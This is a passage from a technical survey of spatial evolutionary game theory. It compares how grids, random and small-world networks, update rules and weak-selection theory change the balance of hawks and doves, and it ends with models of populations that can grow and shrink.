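Under the replicator rule, Tomassini and colleagues confirmed what Hauert and Doebeli had found. The small gain for doves at low r comes from the wandering pairs of hawks described in the previous section. At r = 0 itself, the share of doves is slightly lower again because the prize is worth nothing compared with the injury. A lone hawk then earns exactly as much as the doves around it, so neither copies the other, and many isolated hawks stay in place permanently.

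Under proportional updating, Tomassini and colleagues found that whichever type was in the majority on a random network was even more common on the grid, which neither earlier paper would have suggested. Doves were the majority at low r and hawks at high r, and asynchronous updating made the contrast stronger. A researcher who tested this rule only at r = 0.2 would therefore conclude that space favours doves, while one who tested it only at r = 0.8 would conclude that it favours hawks.

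The effect of timing under best-takes-over is less settled. Roca and colleagues found very similar results with synchronous and asynchronous updating over most games. The important differences were in a region that corresponds to r above about 0.7 in the Hawk-Dove game. This is close to the threshold of 2/3 from the previous section, where counting payoffs showed that a hawk on a straight border that becomes a dove before the others is secure only if r is below 2/3. A border of doves can then advance one site at a time, so it is hard to see why doves should lose their whole advantage without synchronous updating. When r is above 2/3, doves depend on all the hawks along a side switching together.

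### Shared neighbours and small worlds

Tomassini and colleagues found that, under the replicator rule, doves vanish from the grid near r = 0.8 but survive at that value on a random network where players also have eight neighbours on average. So something about the grid besides the number of neighbours helps to explain why they vanish there.

They explain this using the isolated pair of doves from the previous section. Random mixing would leave about 20 per cent doves at r = 0.8, or roughly two in every block of nine sites, so they treated such a pair as typical. On a random network, the two doves almost never share a hawk neighbour, and the pair stays ahead of the surrounding hawks until r reaches 7/8. On the grid, the doves share three hawk neighbours on average, which makes the pair fall behind at about r = 0.78 (0.775 with synchronous updating).

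The average of three conceals a difference between two kinds of pair. If s hawks are shared, a dove is more likely to become a hawk than to convert one of its other hawk neighbours when

s(9r − 6) > (7 − s)(7 − 8r).

A pair of doves keeps its advantage up to r = 0.75 if the two are side by side and share four hawk neighbors, and up to about r = 0.81 if they touch diagonally and share only two. If one dove is lost, the other can survive alone when r is below 7/9.

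Network researchers measure shared neighbours with the clustering coefficient, the proportion of pairs of a player's neighbours who are neighbours of each other. (The term refers to the network, not to clusters of doves.) On the eight-neighbour grid, 12 of the 28 pairs are neighbours, so the coefficient is 3/7. On the random network of 2,500 players it was about 0.003.

Tomassini and colleagues also tested networks between these extremes. In a small-world network, most links are local but a few connect distant players, so anyone can reach anyone else in a small number of steps. Many human social networks have both properties. The researchers started from the grid and replaced each of its 10,000 links, with probability 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, with a link between two randomly chosen players. Even at 0.1, three mutual neighbours have a 73 per cent chance of keeping all their links to one another.

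The small-world networks behaved much more like the grid than the random network. Under the replicator rule, doves disappeared from them at about the same r as on the grid. Shortcuts across the population made little difference as long as most players still shared neighbours. Tomassini and colleagues warn that these networks are only a first approximation to real social networks, which also have communities and change over time.

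Roca and colleagues also tested the role of shared neighbours by comparing grids with random networks in which every player had the same number of neighbours. A square grid with four neighbours per player has no triangles, meaning that no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other. Under the replicator rule, its results were very similar to those of the random network with four neighbours. Grids with six or eight neighbours do have triangles, and their results differed from those of the corresponding random networks.

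Hauert and Doebeli's result thus combined two effects. First, a player with a few permanent neighbours does not meet a representative sample of the population, and that alone lowers the share of doves, even on a random network. This effect fades as the number of neighbours rises. Second, shared neighbours account for the further loss of doves on grids with six or eight neighbours. Most of the shortfall on the four-neighbour grid therefore has little to do with the players' spatial arrangement.

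However, triangles do not fully predict the outcome. Roca and colleagues mention networks of tightly knit groups with few links between them. These networks have a high clustering coefficient but behave like the four-neighbour grid, perhaps because cooperation needs overlapping triangles to spread.

### Players who choose instead of copying

All three rules assume that players copy. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents* (2005), Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues had players reason a little instead. Each player works out whether it would earn more as a hawk or as a dove, assuming its neighbours keep their current strategies. If switching would earn it more, it switches with probability p. It needs to know its neighbours' strategies but not their payoffs. Sysi-Aho and colleagues had in mind people making decisions over much shorter times than the generations of biological evolution.

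They ran the game on a 100 × 100 grid, updating one player at a time. They let it settle for 500 rounds, then averaged the share of doves over the next 500. The value of p affected only the speed. With eight neighbours, about 70 per cent of players were doves at r = 0.2 and about 30 per cent at r = 0.8, where random mixing would give 80 and 20 per cent. Best-reply players thus produced fewer doves than random mixing at r = 0.2 and more at r = 0.8, the reverse of the pattern under the replicator rule.

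Doves also survived at every value of r between 0 and 1. Under a copying rule, a strategy that has disappeared from a neighbourhood can return only from outside it, but a best-reply player surrounded by eight hawks becomes a dove even with no dove to copy.

Two limits on the share of doves follow from counting the links between doves and hawks from both ends. When nobody wants to switch, doves make up at most 1 − r of any dove's neighbours and at least 1 − r of any hawk's. Let F be the share of doves in the population, a the average share of doves among the neighbours of doves, and b their average share among the neighbours of hawks. The two counts of the same links must agree, so

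F(1 − a) = (1 − F)b.

F is smallest if a = 0 and b = 1 − r, and largest if a = 1 − r and b = 1. Therefore

(1 − r)/(2 − r) ≤ F ≤ 1/(1 + r).

At r = 0.8 this allows between 17 and 56 per cent doves. Sysi-Aho and colleagues narrowed the range by looking for small patterns that can repeat across the whole grid without any player wanting to switch. For example, if r is below 1/8, a player prefers to be a hawk only when all eight neighbours are doves. No one then wants to switch in a repeated 3 × 3 block with one hawk in the centre, which gives 8/9 doves, or in a repeated 2 × 2 block with one hawk, which gives 3/4.

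| r | Dove neighbours needed to prefer hawk | Fewest doves | Most doves | Doves with random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/8 | 8 | 75% | 89% | 100% to 87.5% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 7 | 67% | 80% | 87.5% to 75% |
| 1/4 to 3/8 | 6 | 50% | 67% | 75% to 62.5% |
| 3/8 to 1/2 | 5 | 50% | 67% | 62.5% to 50% |
| 1/2 to 5/8 | 4 | 44% | 50% | 50% to 37.5% |
| 5/8 to 3/4 | 3 | 33% | 50% | 37.5% to 25% |
| 3/4 to 7/8 | 2 | 22% | 33% | 25% to 12.5% |
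| 7/8 to 1 | 1 | 11% | 25% | 12.5% to 0% |

The simulated shares fell between these limits and formed eight steps, because a change in r has no effect until it changes the number in the second column. The regular patterns never appeared. From a random start, players settled into irregular arrangements that differed from run to run. They differed most near r = 0.5, where many more arrangements satisfy everyone, because there are 70 ways to place four doves among eight neighbours and only 8 ways to place one.

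Players settle down when they switch one at a time. If all the dissatisfied players switched together, a field of hawks would become a field of doves and then change back. Sysi-Aho and colleagues expected such oscillations with synchronous updating and thought a small p would dampen them. *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* describes similar patterns and steps on eight-neighbour grids when players have a memory. It also describes large oscillations when that memory is as short as possible.

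Roca and colleagues later tested best-reply players on grids, random networks and networks with very unequal numbers of neighbours. In the Hawk-Dove game, the outcome was always close to that of a well-mixed population, apart from the steps. So the rise and fall around 1 − r in Sysi-Aho and colleagues' results has little to do with the grid and comes mainly from players having only whole numbers of dove neighbours.

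### Many games under the same rules

Roca and colleagues varied two payoffs independently, as Hauert had done in 2002, because testing only a single line of games can make a result seem more general than it is. The exploiter's payoff T ran from 0 to 2 and the exploited player's payoff S from −1 to 1. These ranges include the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Hawk-Dove game and the Stag Hunt, where the best reply is to match the opponent's move. They simulated populations of 10,000 players for 10,000 generations and averaged 100 runs.

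*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* repeats Hauert's survey because of two objections to it. The first is that his runs, for the rules that involve chance, were more than ten times too short for the population to settle. The second is that he compared grids only with well-mixed populations, so he could not separate the effect of space from the effect of having few neighbours.

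With eight neighbours, the grid helped doves up to about T = 1.7 under best-takes-over, but only up to about T = 1.15 under the replicator rule. Above those values it harmed them. Since T = 1 + r in the Hawk-Dove game, these thresholds correspond to r values of about 0.7 and 0.15.

This also limits the 1996 result. Even best-takes-over, the rule most favourable to doves, did not favour them at every r. Roca and colleagues found that doves made an important gain under this rule only on grids with six or eight neighbours, where adjacent players share neighbours. This fits Hauert's earlier simulations, in which four neighbours generally favoured hawks.

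Under the replicator rule, the grid raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt and lowered it in the Hawk-Dove game. Roca and colleagues trace both effects to shared neighbours, which help to preserve places where cooperators happen to be dense at the start. In the Stag Hunt, these patches grow because a player with many cooperators nearby does best by cooperating. In the Hawk-Dove game, a player who sees a larger share of doves nearby than in the stable mix does best as a hawk, so the patch loses doves. This explanation does not involve branching shapes, but it relies on the same property of the payoffs as Hauert and Doebeli's.

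The order of death and reproduction can also matter. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, compared two processes. In one, a player reproduces with a probability that depends on its payoff, and its offspring replaces a neighbour. In the other, a random player dies first and its neighbours compete for the empty site. The second is slightly better for cooperators because players who compete for an empty site are usually not direct neighbours. In the first, a cooperator competes with a defector next to it, whose payoff it has just raised. Hauert still found that space often harmed cooperation in snowdrift-type games, and that the size of the effect was quite sensitive to the update rule.

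Roca and colleagues also varied how strongly payoffs influence copying. Under the Fermi rule, a site picks a random neighbour and copies it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the neighbour's payoff minus the site's own. If the neighbour earned 1 more, the probability is 99.995 per cent when β = 10, about 73 per cent when β = 1 and barely above one half when β = 0.01. A site can also copy a neighbour who earned less. At β = 10, the results on the eight-neighbour grid resembled those of the replicator rule, with a loss of doves. As β fell, the difference between the grid and a well-mixed population shrank, and at the lowest values little of it remained. Those low values are also where mathematicians can calculate the effect of a network without a simulation.

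## Can the effect of space be calculated instead of simulated?

Mathematicians can calculate how space changes the share of doves when payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom (weak selection). *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) uses an approximation to derive a short formula for the effect, and probabilists later proved a similar formula for grids in three or more dimensions. The update rule matters a lot here too. When r is above 1/2, one common rule gives fewer doves than random mixing and another gives more.

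### Weak selection and three update rules

Ohtsuki and Nowak gave each player a fitness of 1 − w + wP, where P is the player's payoff from its neighbours and w is the strength of selection. If w = 1, fitness equals payoff. If w = 0.01, a payoff of 4 gives a fitness of 1.03 and a payoff of 8 gives 1.07, so doubling the payoff raises fitness by only about 4 per cent.

They studied networks in which every player has k neighbours, and compared three rules.

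- Under birth-death updating, one player from the whole population reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, each with a chance proportional to its fitness.
- Under imitation updating, a random player either keeps its strategy or adopts a neighbour's, again with chances proportional to fitness. This is proportional updating with one site changing at a time.

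They also showed that the Fermi rule, in which a player compares itself with one random neighbour, leads to the same equation as birth-death updating when selection is weak.

### Counting pairs of neighbours

In a well-mixed population, everyone's average payoff can be calculated from the share of doves, x, but on a network x is not enough, because strategies spread to nearby sites and so neighbours tend to be alike. An exact calculation would need the frequency of every possible arrangement of neighbours, neighbours of neighbours and so on.

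Pair approximation uses only the frequencies of neighbouring pairs: dove with dove, dove with hawk, and hawk with hawk. It ignores everything further away. For example, if a hawk has a dove on one side, the method assumes that its other neighbours are doves as often as any hawk's neighbours are.

Weak selection makes these pair frequencies easy to find. Most copying is then practically random, so the local arrangement of players settles quickly while the overall share of doves changes slowly. Ohtsuki and Nowak could therefore calculate the local arrangement as if payoffs had no effect and x were fixed.

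Suppose that a dove has just filled an empty site. One of its k neighbours is its parent, which is certainly a dove. The other k − 1 are two steps away from the parent, so their strategies depend on the parent's only through the player who used to occupy the site. When the pair frequencies stop changing, the chances are as follows, in the form given by *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*:

chance that a dove's neighbour is a dove = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1)

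chance that a hawk's neighbour is a dove = x − x/(k − 1)

When each player has eight neighbours and 30 per cent of players are doves, doves make up on average 40 per cent of a dove's neighbours and about 26 per cent of a hawk's.

These two chances are enough to find the stable mix under birth-death updating. The share of doves changes only when a dove replaces a neighbouring hawk or a hawk replaces a neighbouring dove, so the stable mix depends on how a neighbouring dove and hawk compare. The dove has k − 1 other neighbours, of whom 1 + (k − 2)x are doves on average. The hawk has an average of (k − 2)x doves among its other neighbours, and the dove it is paired with brings its total to 1 + (k − 2)x. Both players therefore have the same average number of dove neighbours.

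As the previous section showed, hawk and dove do equally well in the same surroundings when a share 1 − r of the neighbours are doves. The population is therefore in balance when

1 + (k − 2)x = k(1 − r),

which rearranges to

x = 1 − r + (1 − 2r)/(k − 2).

With k = 8 and r = 0.7, the players in mixed pairs must have 2.4 dove neighbours on average, so the fraction of doves, x, is 1.4/6, or about 23 per cent. Random mixing would give 30 per cent.

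The formula raises the share of doves when r is below 1/2 and lowers it when r is above 1/2. This happens because a player in a mixed pair always has at least one neighbour of the other type, so the mix of hawks and doves around these players is closer to half and half than the mix in the population. If 30 per cent of their neighbours are doves, doves must make up less than 30 per cent of the population.

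### The replicator equation on graphs

Ohtsuki and Nowak's general result covers any number of strategies. Under weak selection, the strategies' shares follow the ordinary replicator equation with a correction added to what strategy i earns against strategy j. The table gives these corrections, where a(i,j) is the original payoff. Its last column gives the correction to a dove's payoff against a hawk in the rescaled Hawk-Dove game. A hawk's payoff against a dove falls by the same amount.

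| Update rule | Correction in any game | Correction for doves |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | [a(i,i) + a(i,j) − a(j,i) − a(j,j)] / (k − 2) | (1 − 2r)/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)a(i,i) + a(i,j) − a(j,i) − (k + 1)a(j,j)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] | [(k + 1) − 2r] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)a(i,i) + 3a(i,j) − 3a(j,i) − (k + 3)a(j,j)] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] | [(k + 3) − 6r] / [(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

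If the correction is m, a dove's advantage over a hawk in the modified game is 1 − r + m − x. The stable share of doves is therefore 1 − r + m. For birth-death updating this agrees with the count of mixed pairs. For death-birth updating it gives

x = 1 − r + [(k + 1) − 2r] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

This is above 1 − r for every r between 0 and 1, because k + 1 is always greater than 2r. Imitation updating also favours doves at every r, because k is at least 3, so k + 3 is at least 6.

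The table below gives the shares for eight neighbours. A result above 1 means doves take over the population, and one below 0 means hawks do.

| r | Random mixing | Birth-death | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 77% | 86% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 65% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 23% | 44% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 23% | 18% |

The rules differ because they weight two parts of the correction differently. Ohtsuki and Nowak call these parts assortativeness and spite. Assortativeness compares what each strategy earns against its own kind, and it favours doves, who earn 1 from each other while hawks earn 0. Spite compares what the two strategies earn from each other, and it favours hawks by 2r. Birth-death updating weights the two parts equally, so hawks benefit once 2r exceeds 1. With k neighbours, death-birth updating gives assortativeness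 k + 1 times as much weight as spite, or nine times with eight neighbours.

Hauert's comparison of the two processes in the previous section explains why the weights differ. A dove helps its rivals more when they are its direct neighbours, as they are under birth-death updating.

The Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the update rule in the same way. Defectors always win under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, cooperators win if the benefit of cooperation is more than k times its cost, and under imitation they win if it is more than k + 2 times the cost.

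### When one strategy takes over

Under random mixing, hawks and doves coexist at every r between 0 and 1. With birth-death updating on a network where each individual has k neighbours, doves take over when r is below 1/k and disappear when r is above (k − 1)/k. With eight neighbours, these limits are 1/8 and 7/8, and the share of doves never differs from its value under random mixing by more than 1/8.

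The upper limit is the same as the threshold for an isolated pair of doves on a random network with no shared neighbours. They match because even when doves are very rare, a dove that borders a hawk has one dove neighbour on average, so it is typically in the same situation as a dove in an isolated pair.

Under death-birth updating, doves take over when r is below (k + 1)/[k(k − 1)], which is about 0.16 for k = 8 neighbours. They never disappear if r is below 1. As k grows, all the corrections shrink and the shares approach those of a well-mixed population.

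Ohtsuki and Nowak compared the birth-death result with Hauert and Doebeli's simulations, in which doves often lost. They noted that one of the update rules in those simulations was equivalent to comparing two neighbours, which behaves like birth-death updating. They claimed only qualitative agreement, because selection in the simulations was not weak. The quantitative difference is large. In the formula, doves gain for r up to 0.5, but in the simulations using the replicator rule on the eight-neighbour grid, they gained only for r up to about 0.1.

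The result for imitation fits the earlier simulations less well. The formula gives more doves than 1 − r at every r, but Tomassini and colleagues simulated proportional updating and found fewer than 1 − r when r was high. This could be because their grid had shared neighbours, which pair approximation ignores, or because their selection was stronger than the formula assumes.

### Games as perturbed voter models

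Pair approximation assumes that more distant players do not matter, so it is not a proof. Cox, Durrett and Perkins developed a rigorous method in *Voter model perturbations and reaction diffusion equations*, and Durrett (2014) applied it to games in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*.

If w = 0, payoffs have no effect and each site copies a random neighbour from time to time. Probabilists call this the voter model because the sites resemble voters who adopt their neighbours' opinions. A game with weak selection is a voter model with a small perturbation.

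The voter model is manageable because we can trace strategies back in time. A player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. This chain of sources forms a random walk over the grid. If the walks from two players meet, both players have inherited the same strategy; otherwise, their strategies are independent.

On a cubic grid, where each site has six neighbours, the walks from two adjacent sites have about a 34 per cent chance of meeting. Pair approximation with k = 6 gives only 20 per cent because it treats the network as a tree, where two walks that separate can meet again only by retracing their steps. On a grid, they can also meet by many other routes.

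The effect of space under birth-death updating depends on three walks: from a player, from one of its neighbours, and from a neighbour of that neighbour. Let p₁ be the probability that none of the walks ever meet, and p₂ the probability that the two neighbours' walks meet each other but never meet the player's. Space enters the result only through the ratio θ = p₂/p₁. Durrett reports simulations by Yuan Zhang that put p₁ between 0.32 and 0.33 on the cubic grid. Because p₁ + 2p₂ is the known chance that the walks from two adjacent sites never meet, 0.66, p₂ is about 0.17 and θ is about 0.5. (Durrett prints 0.64 because of two swapped digits in a constant.)

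Over long distances and times, the local share of doves then follows a partial differential equation with two terms. One smooths out differences between places, as heat flow evens out the temperature of a metal bar. The other is the replicator equation for a modified game. Durrett proved that if both strategies persist in the modified game, they also coexist on the infinite grid, and that their shares approach those of the modified game as w goes to zero.

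To obtain the modified game, first subtract a constant from each column of the payoff table so that every strategy earns zero against itself. This does not affect the replicator equation, because everyone's payoff against a given opponent changes by the same amount. If the resulting payoffs are G(i,j), the modified payoffs are

H(i,j) = (1 + θ)G(i,j) − θG(j,i).

*Spatial Evolutionary Games* (Durrett and Nanda, 2018) also introduces the Hawk-Dove game with the example V = 4 and C = 6. After the subtraction, a hawk earns 2 against a dove and a dove earns 1 against a hawk. With θ = 0.5, the hawk's payoff becomes 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 and the dove's becomes 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The stable share of doves is 0.5/(0.5 + 2.5), or one sixth, which is half the share under random mixing.

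For any r, the share of doves is

x = 1 − r + θ(1 − 2r).

This is Ohtsuki and Nowak's birth-death formula with θ in place of 1/(k − 2). Durrett showed that θ equals 1/(k − 2) when the walks behave as they would on a tree. On the cubic grid, 1/(k − 2) is 0.25, so pair approximation gives the right direction for the effect but only half its size. At r = 0.7, pair approximation gives 20 per cent doves, while the rigorous theory gives about 10 per cent.

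### Death-birth updating on the cubic grid

Death-birth updating requires a second constant. Durrett's general equation and Zhang's estimates give a correction of about 0.615 − 0.593r on the cubic grid. This is positive for every r between 0 and 1, so space again favours doves.

Durrett's worked example of the snowdrift game gives an effect of the opposite sign. He reports that at r = 0.62 space reduces cooperation under both rules, in line with Hauert and Doebeli. But the example subtracts the payoff for mutual defection from an exploited cooperator's payoff, whereas his general equation subtracts the exploiter's payoff. With the general equation, death-birth updating gives about 63 per cent doves, compared with 38 per cent under random mixing and 26 per cent under birth-death updating.

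Another theorem in Durrett's paper implies that under death-birth updating, doves are in the majority when r is below (k + 1)/[2(k − 1)], which is 0.7 for k = 6. The corrected calculation and pair approximation are both consistent with this, giving 50 per cent doves at r = 0.7.

Under birth-death updating, the threshold is always 1/2, as in a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends this result to a broad class of finite networks, apart from a small adjustment for population size. Under birth-death updating, these networks can make the majority larger, but they don't change which strategy is in the majority.

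Durrett also considered one of Killingback and Doebeli's main cases, with V = 2 and C = 4.4, and found fewer hawks than random mixing would give. This agrees with their simulations, but the theory does not explain them, because under best-takes-over only the ranking of payoffs matters and making selection weaker changes nothing. The agreement also depends on r, which is about 0.45 here. When r is above 1/2, birth-death updating reduces the share of doves, while best-takes-over still increases it until r reaches about 0.7.

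### A test with cancer cells

In *Spatial evolutionary games with weak selection*, Nanda and Durrett (2017) checked the theory against simulations of a game from cancer research. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori had studied pancreatic tumours in which some cells produce a growth factor and others, the free riders, use it without producing any. In the model, a producer earns 1 against either type. A free rider earns λ > 1 against a producer and nothing against another free rider.

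Subtracting 1 from what each type earns against a producer turns this game between producers and free riders into a Hawk-Dove game. The free riders are hawks, the producers are doves, and r is 1 − 1/λ. Under random mixing, the share of doves is 1/λ. *A simple evolutionary game* (Ma and Durrett, 2017) gives the theory's prediction for the cubic grid with birth-death updating, which is a share of 2/λ − 0.5. Doves should therefore take over when λ is below 4/3 and disappear when it is above 4.

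Nanda and Durrett reported the shares of free riders. The table converts them to shares of doves and adds the values for random mixing.

| λ | r | Random mixing | Simulation, w = 1/2 | Simulation, w = 1/10 | Theory for very small w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 0.25 | 75% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 3/2 | 0.33 | 67% | 81% | 84% | 83% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% | 21% | 18% | 17% |
| 3.5 | 0.71 | 29% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
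| 4 | 0.75 | 25% | 4% | 2% | 0% |

The simulations are within two percentage points of the theory at w = 1/10 and within five at w = 1/2. Nanda and Durrett also list results for the "original game", apparently with the payoffs at full strength, where the share of doves runs from 89 per cent at λ = 4/3 to 11 per cent at λ = 4. These results are further from the theory, but they are still on the same side of the random-mixing values as the theory is. In this game, then, a calculation for very weak selection gives the right direction for the effect of space well outside the range for which anyone has proved it.

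The doves in these simulations did not form large clusters. In a slice through a grid of a million sites at λ = 3, Nanda and Durrett saw "very little spatial structure". When they started a similar game with a strip of one strategy between two strips of the other, the borders dissolved. Even so, the players were not randomly mixed. When one sixth of the players are doves, the voter model implies that nearly half of a dove's neighbours are doves. Small, scattered groups of related players are enough to change the share of doves considerably.

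### Flat grids, triangles and strong selection

The simulations in earlier sections mostly used flat grids, which the theorem for three or more dimensions does not cover. Two random walks on a flat grid always meet eventually, so in the voter model any two players, however far apart, end up with the same strategy. Patches of a single strategy keep growing, so there is no stable mixture that the game could disturb. The chance that three walks have all avoided one another also falls much faster than the chance that two have, so θ keeps rising as selection gets weaker instead of settling.

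Ma and Durrett avoided this by letting the neighbourhood grow slowly with the population. On a grid of N sites with w = 1/N, each player interacts with everyone in a square that extends c√(log N) sites in every direction, where c is a constant. For a million sites and c = 1, each player has 48 neighbours and the limiting formula gives a θ of about 0.8, whereas pair approximation for 48 neighbours would give about 0.02. Their proof relies on the growing neighbourhood, but they think coexistence can occur without it.

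The number of neighbours is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a flat grid when selection is extremely weak. The percentages for k = 8 in the earlier table describe a large random network in which everyone has eight neighbours, so they are less reliable for the Moore neighbourhood.

Triangles in the network are part of the reason. Cassese (2018) points out in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* that pair approximation works well only when few of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other. The Moore neighbourhood fails this condition because adjacent players share three neighbours on average. Larger loops also matter. The cubic grid has many squares but no triangles, and pair approximation still captures only half of the birth-death effect there.

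Selection must also be strong enough to overcome chance. In *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, Cox and Durrett (2015) identified three ranges of selection strength, w, for finite grids in three or more dimensions with opposite edges joined. For a three-dimensional grid with a million sites, the boundaries between these ranges are roughly w = 0.0001 and w = 0.000001.

- Well above 0.0001 (but still small), different parts of the grid can have different shares of doves, which follow the partial differential equation.
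- Between the two values, strategies spread across the whole grid faster than selection changes their shares. One share then describes the entire grid and follows the modified replicator equation.
- Well below 0.000001, the effect of selection vanishes and chance alone decides what happens.

In *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, Chen (2020) proved that death-birth updating leads to a modified replicator equation on many other networks, including some where players have different numbers of neighbours. Selection must again be weak, but its strength must be much larger than 1/N. The proof does not require the network to resemble a tree. The drawback of this generality is that the equation contains constants that depend on the network and may be hard to calculate. The proof does not recover Ohtsuki and Nowak's explicit formula for every game on a random network.

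Much less is known about strong selection. *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (2015) proves some results for death-birth updating without assuming weak selection. It finds that the range of payoffs that allows coexistence is smaller on grids with fewer dimensions or shorter-range interactions. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2017), Allen, Lippner and colleagues solved the case of weak selection for any network by calculating how long random walks take to meet. But they note that the problem for arbitrary strengths of selection belongs to a class for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm.

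## Why do models of separate individuals disagree with differential equations?

Almost all the models so far keep the population at a fixed size. Every site holds one player, so a strategy can spread only by replacing the other. Real animals can also become scarce and leave places empty. In 1994 Rick Durrett and the ecologist Simon Levin modelled, in four ways, a population of hawks and doves that could grow, shrink and die out. For some payoffs, both types die out in the differential equations but not in the models with separate individuals.

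### Four descriptions of one population

Durrett and Levin (1994), in *The importance of being discrete (and spatial)*, compared the following kinds of model.

- Mean-field equations describe only the total numbers of hawks and doves in a well-mixed population. The replicator equation is of this kind.
- A patch model puts countable individuals into groups. Everyone in a patch meets everyone else there, and a migrant is equally likely to arrive in any other patch, so there is no geography.
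- A reaction-diffusion equation describes the density of each type at every point of a map. Births and deaths change the density locally, and movement smooths it out. The density can take any value, including a millionth of a hawk.
- An interacting particle system follows individuals on a grid, where births, deaths and moves happen at random times.

These models differ in three features that are easy to confuse. The table also includes two models from earlier sections because they combine these features differently.

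| Model | Local interaction | Countable individuals | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field equations | No | No | No |
| Reaction-diffusion equation | Yes | No | No |
| Patches without geography | Only within a patch | Yes | Yes |
| Individuals on a grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Killingback and Doebeli's 1996 grid | Yes | Yes | Only in the starting arrangement and in ties |
| A small well-mixed population | No | Yes | Yes |

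### A population that can grow and shrink

Durrett and Levin built on a model that Brown and Hansell published in 1987. *Stochastic Spatial Models* (Durrett, 1999) gives a version on a square grid where each site can hold any number of hawks and doves.

- Each individual moves at a constant rate to one of the four nearest sites.
- Each individual dies at a rate of κ times the number of individuals on its site.
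- Each individual reproduces at a rate equal to its average payoff against the mix of hawks and doves in the 5 × 5 square around it, which includes its own site. A negative payoff acts as an additional death rate.

The birth rate has an upper limit because it depends only on the proportions of the two types. The death rate has no upper limit, so the population cannot grow indefinitely.

Let x be the share of hawks, n the average number of individuals per site, f_H and f_D the average payoffs of hawks and doves, and f̄ the average payoff of everyone. If the sites were independent of one another, the population would follow the mean-field equations

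dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_H − f_D)

dn/dt = n(f̄ − κn).

Crowding kills hawks and doves at the same rate, so it cancels out of the equation for x, leaving the replicator equation. Under the new equation for n, the population settles at f̄/κ individuals per site if f̄ settles at a positive value, and dies out if f̄ stays negative. With V = 4 and C = 6, an all-dove population would have three times the average payoff of the stable mix, so it would be three times as large.

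Population size does not affect the stable mix here, but it can in other models, even those without space. Krivan, Galanthy and Cressman (2018) showed that the Hawk-Dove equilibrium depends on population size once a model accounts for how long different contests take.

Durrett illustrates three cases with these payoffs.

| Encounter | Each type does better among the other | Each type resists invasion | Hawks always earn more |
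|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk against hawk | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Hawk against dove | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Dove against hawk | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Dove against dove | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

He calls all three "hawks and doves", but only the left-hand column has the main property of the Hawk-Dove game, which is that the best reply is the opposite of the opponent's strategy. The right-hand column has the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

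### When each type does better among the other

With the left-hand payoffs, hawks and doves earn the same when 5/7 of the population are hawks, and in the mean-field equations the population converges to that proportion from any starting mixture. Durrett and Levin found that the other three models also had a single equilibrium containing both types. They expected all four models to agree in most cases where the mean-field equations have one equilibrium that attracts every starting mixture.

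They agreed that both types survive, but not necessarily in the same proportions, and the agreement does not extend to every model on a grid. *Evolutionary Games as Interacting Particle Systems* (Evilsizor, 2016), a dissertation that includes joint work with Nicolas Lanchier, studies grids where every site is always occupied and selection need not be weak. It calls a strategy selfish if its users earn more from one another than the other type earns from them, and altruistic if they earn less. Hawks, like doves, are altruistic when C exceeds V, because a hawk earns (V − C)/2 from another hawk, which is less than the 0 a dove earns from a hawk.

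Under the replicator equation, two altruistic strategies always coexist. Evilsizor proved that they also coexist on a grid if players switch to the best reply to their neighbours. Under death-birth updating, the range of payoffs that allows coexistence is smaller than under the replicator equation for any grid dimension and interaction range, so either hawks or doves can take over in a Hawk-Dove game.

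Durrett and Levin's rules make coexistence easier because players respond to others within a 5 × 5 square and move around. Durrett explains that spatial models come closer to mean-field equations as individuals interact over longer distances or mix faster.

Local interaction can disturb the balance between hawks and doves even without chance. Aydogmus (2018), in *Discovering the effect of nonlocal payoff calculation on the stabilty of ESS*, divided a habitat into equally populated patches. Individuals compete with others in their own patch and the neighbouring ones. Most offspring replace someone in the patch where they were born, and a proportion μ replace someone in a neighbouring patch. When the patches are very large, chance averages out and each patch follows a replicator equation linked to those of its neighbours.

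Every patch can then hold the usual share V/C of hawks, but this uniform state is unstable if μ is small enough. Suppose the patches form a ring, and the share of hawks alternates between V/C + ε and V/C − ε, where ε is small. A patch with too few hawks has two neighbours with too many, so the average share over the three patches is above V/C by (2ε − ε)/3 = ε/3. Doves therefore earn more than hawks in the patch that already has extra doves, and the difference between patches grows.

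Migration works against this by mixing the patches. With the rescaled payoffs and selection of strength w, working out the growth of a small ε from Aydogmus's equations gives the condition

μ < w r(1 − r)/6.

At r = 0.5, the pattern grows if μ is less than w/24. This growth requires competition between patches. If players met only others in their own patch, an excess of doves would always favour hawks, and small differences would fade.

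Hutson, Vickers and Budd (1993) asked in *Spatial patterns in population conflicts* whether diffusion could produce lasting patterns in evolutionary games. If both strategies spread equally fast and individuals compete only with others at the same location, diffusion cannot disturb the uniform mix of hawks and doves.

### When each type resists invasion

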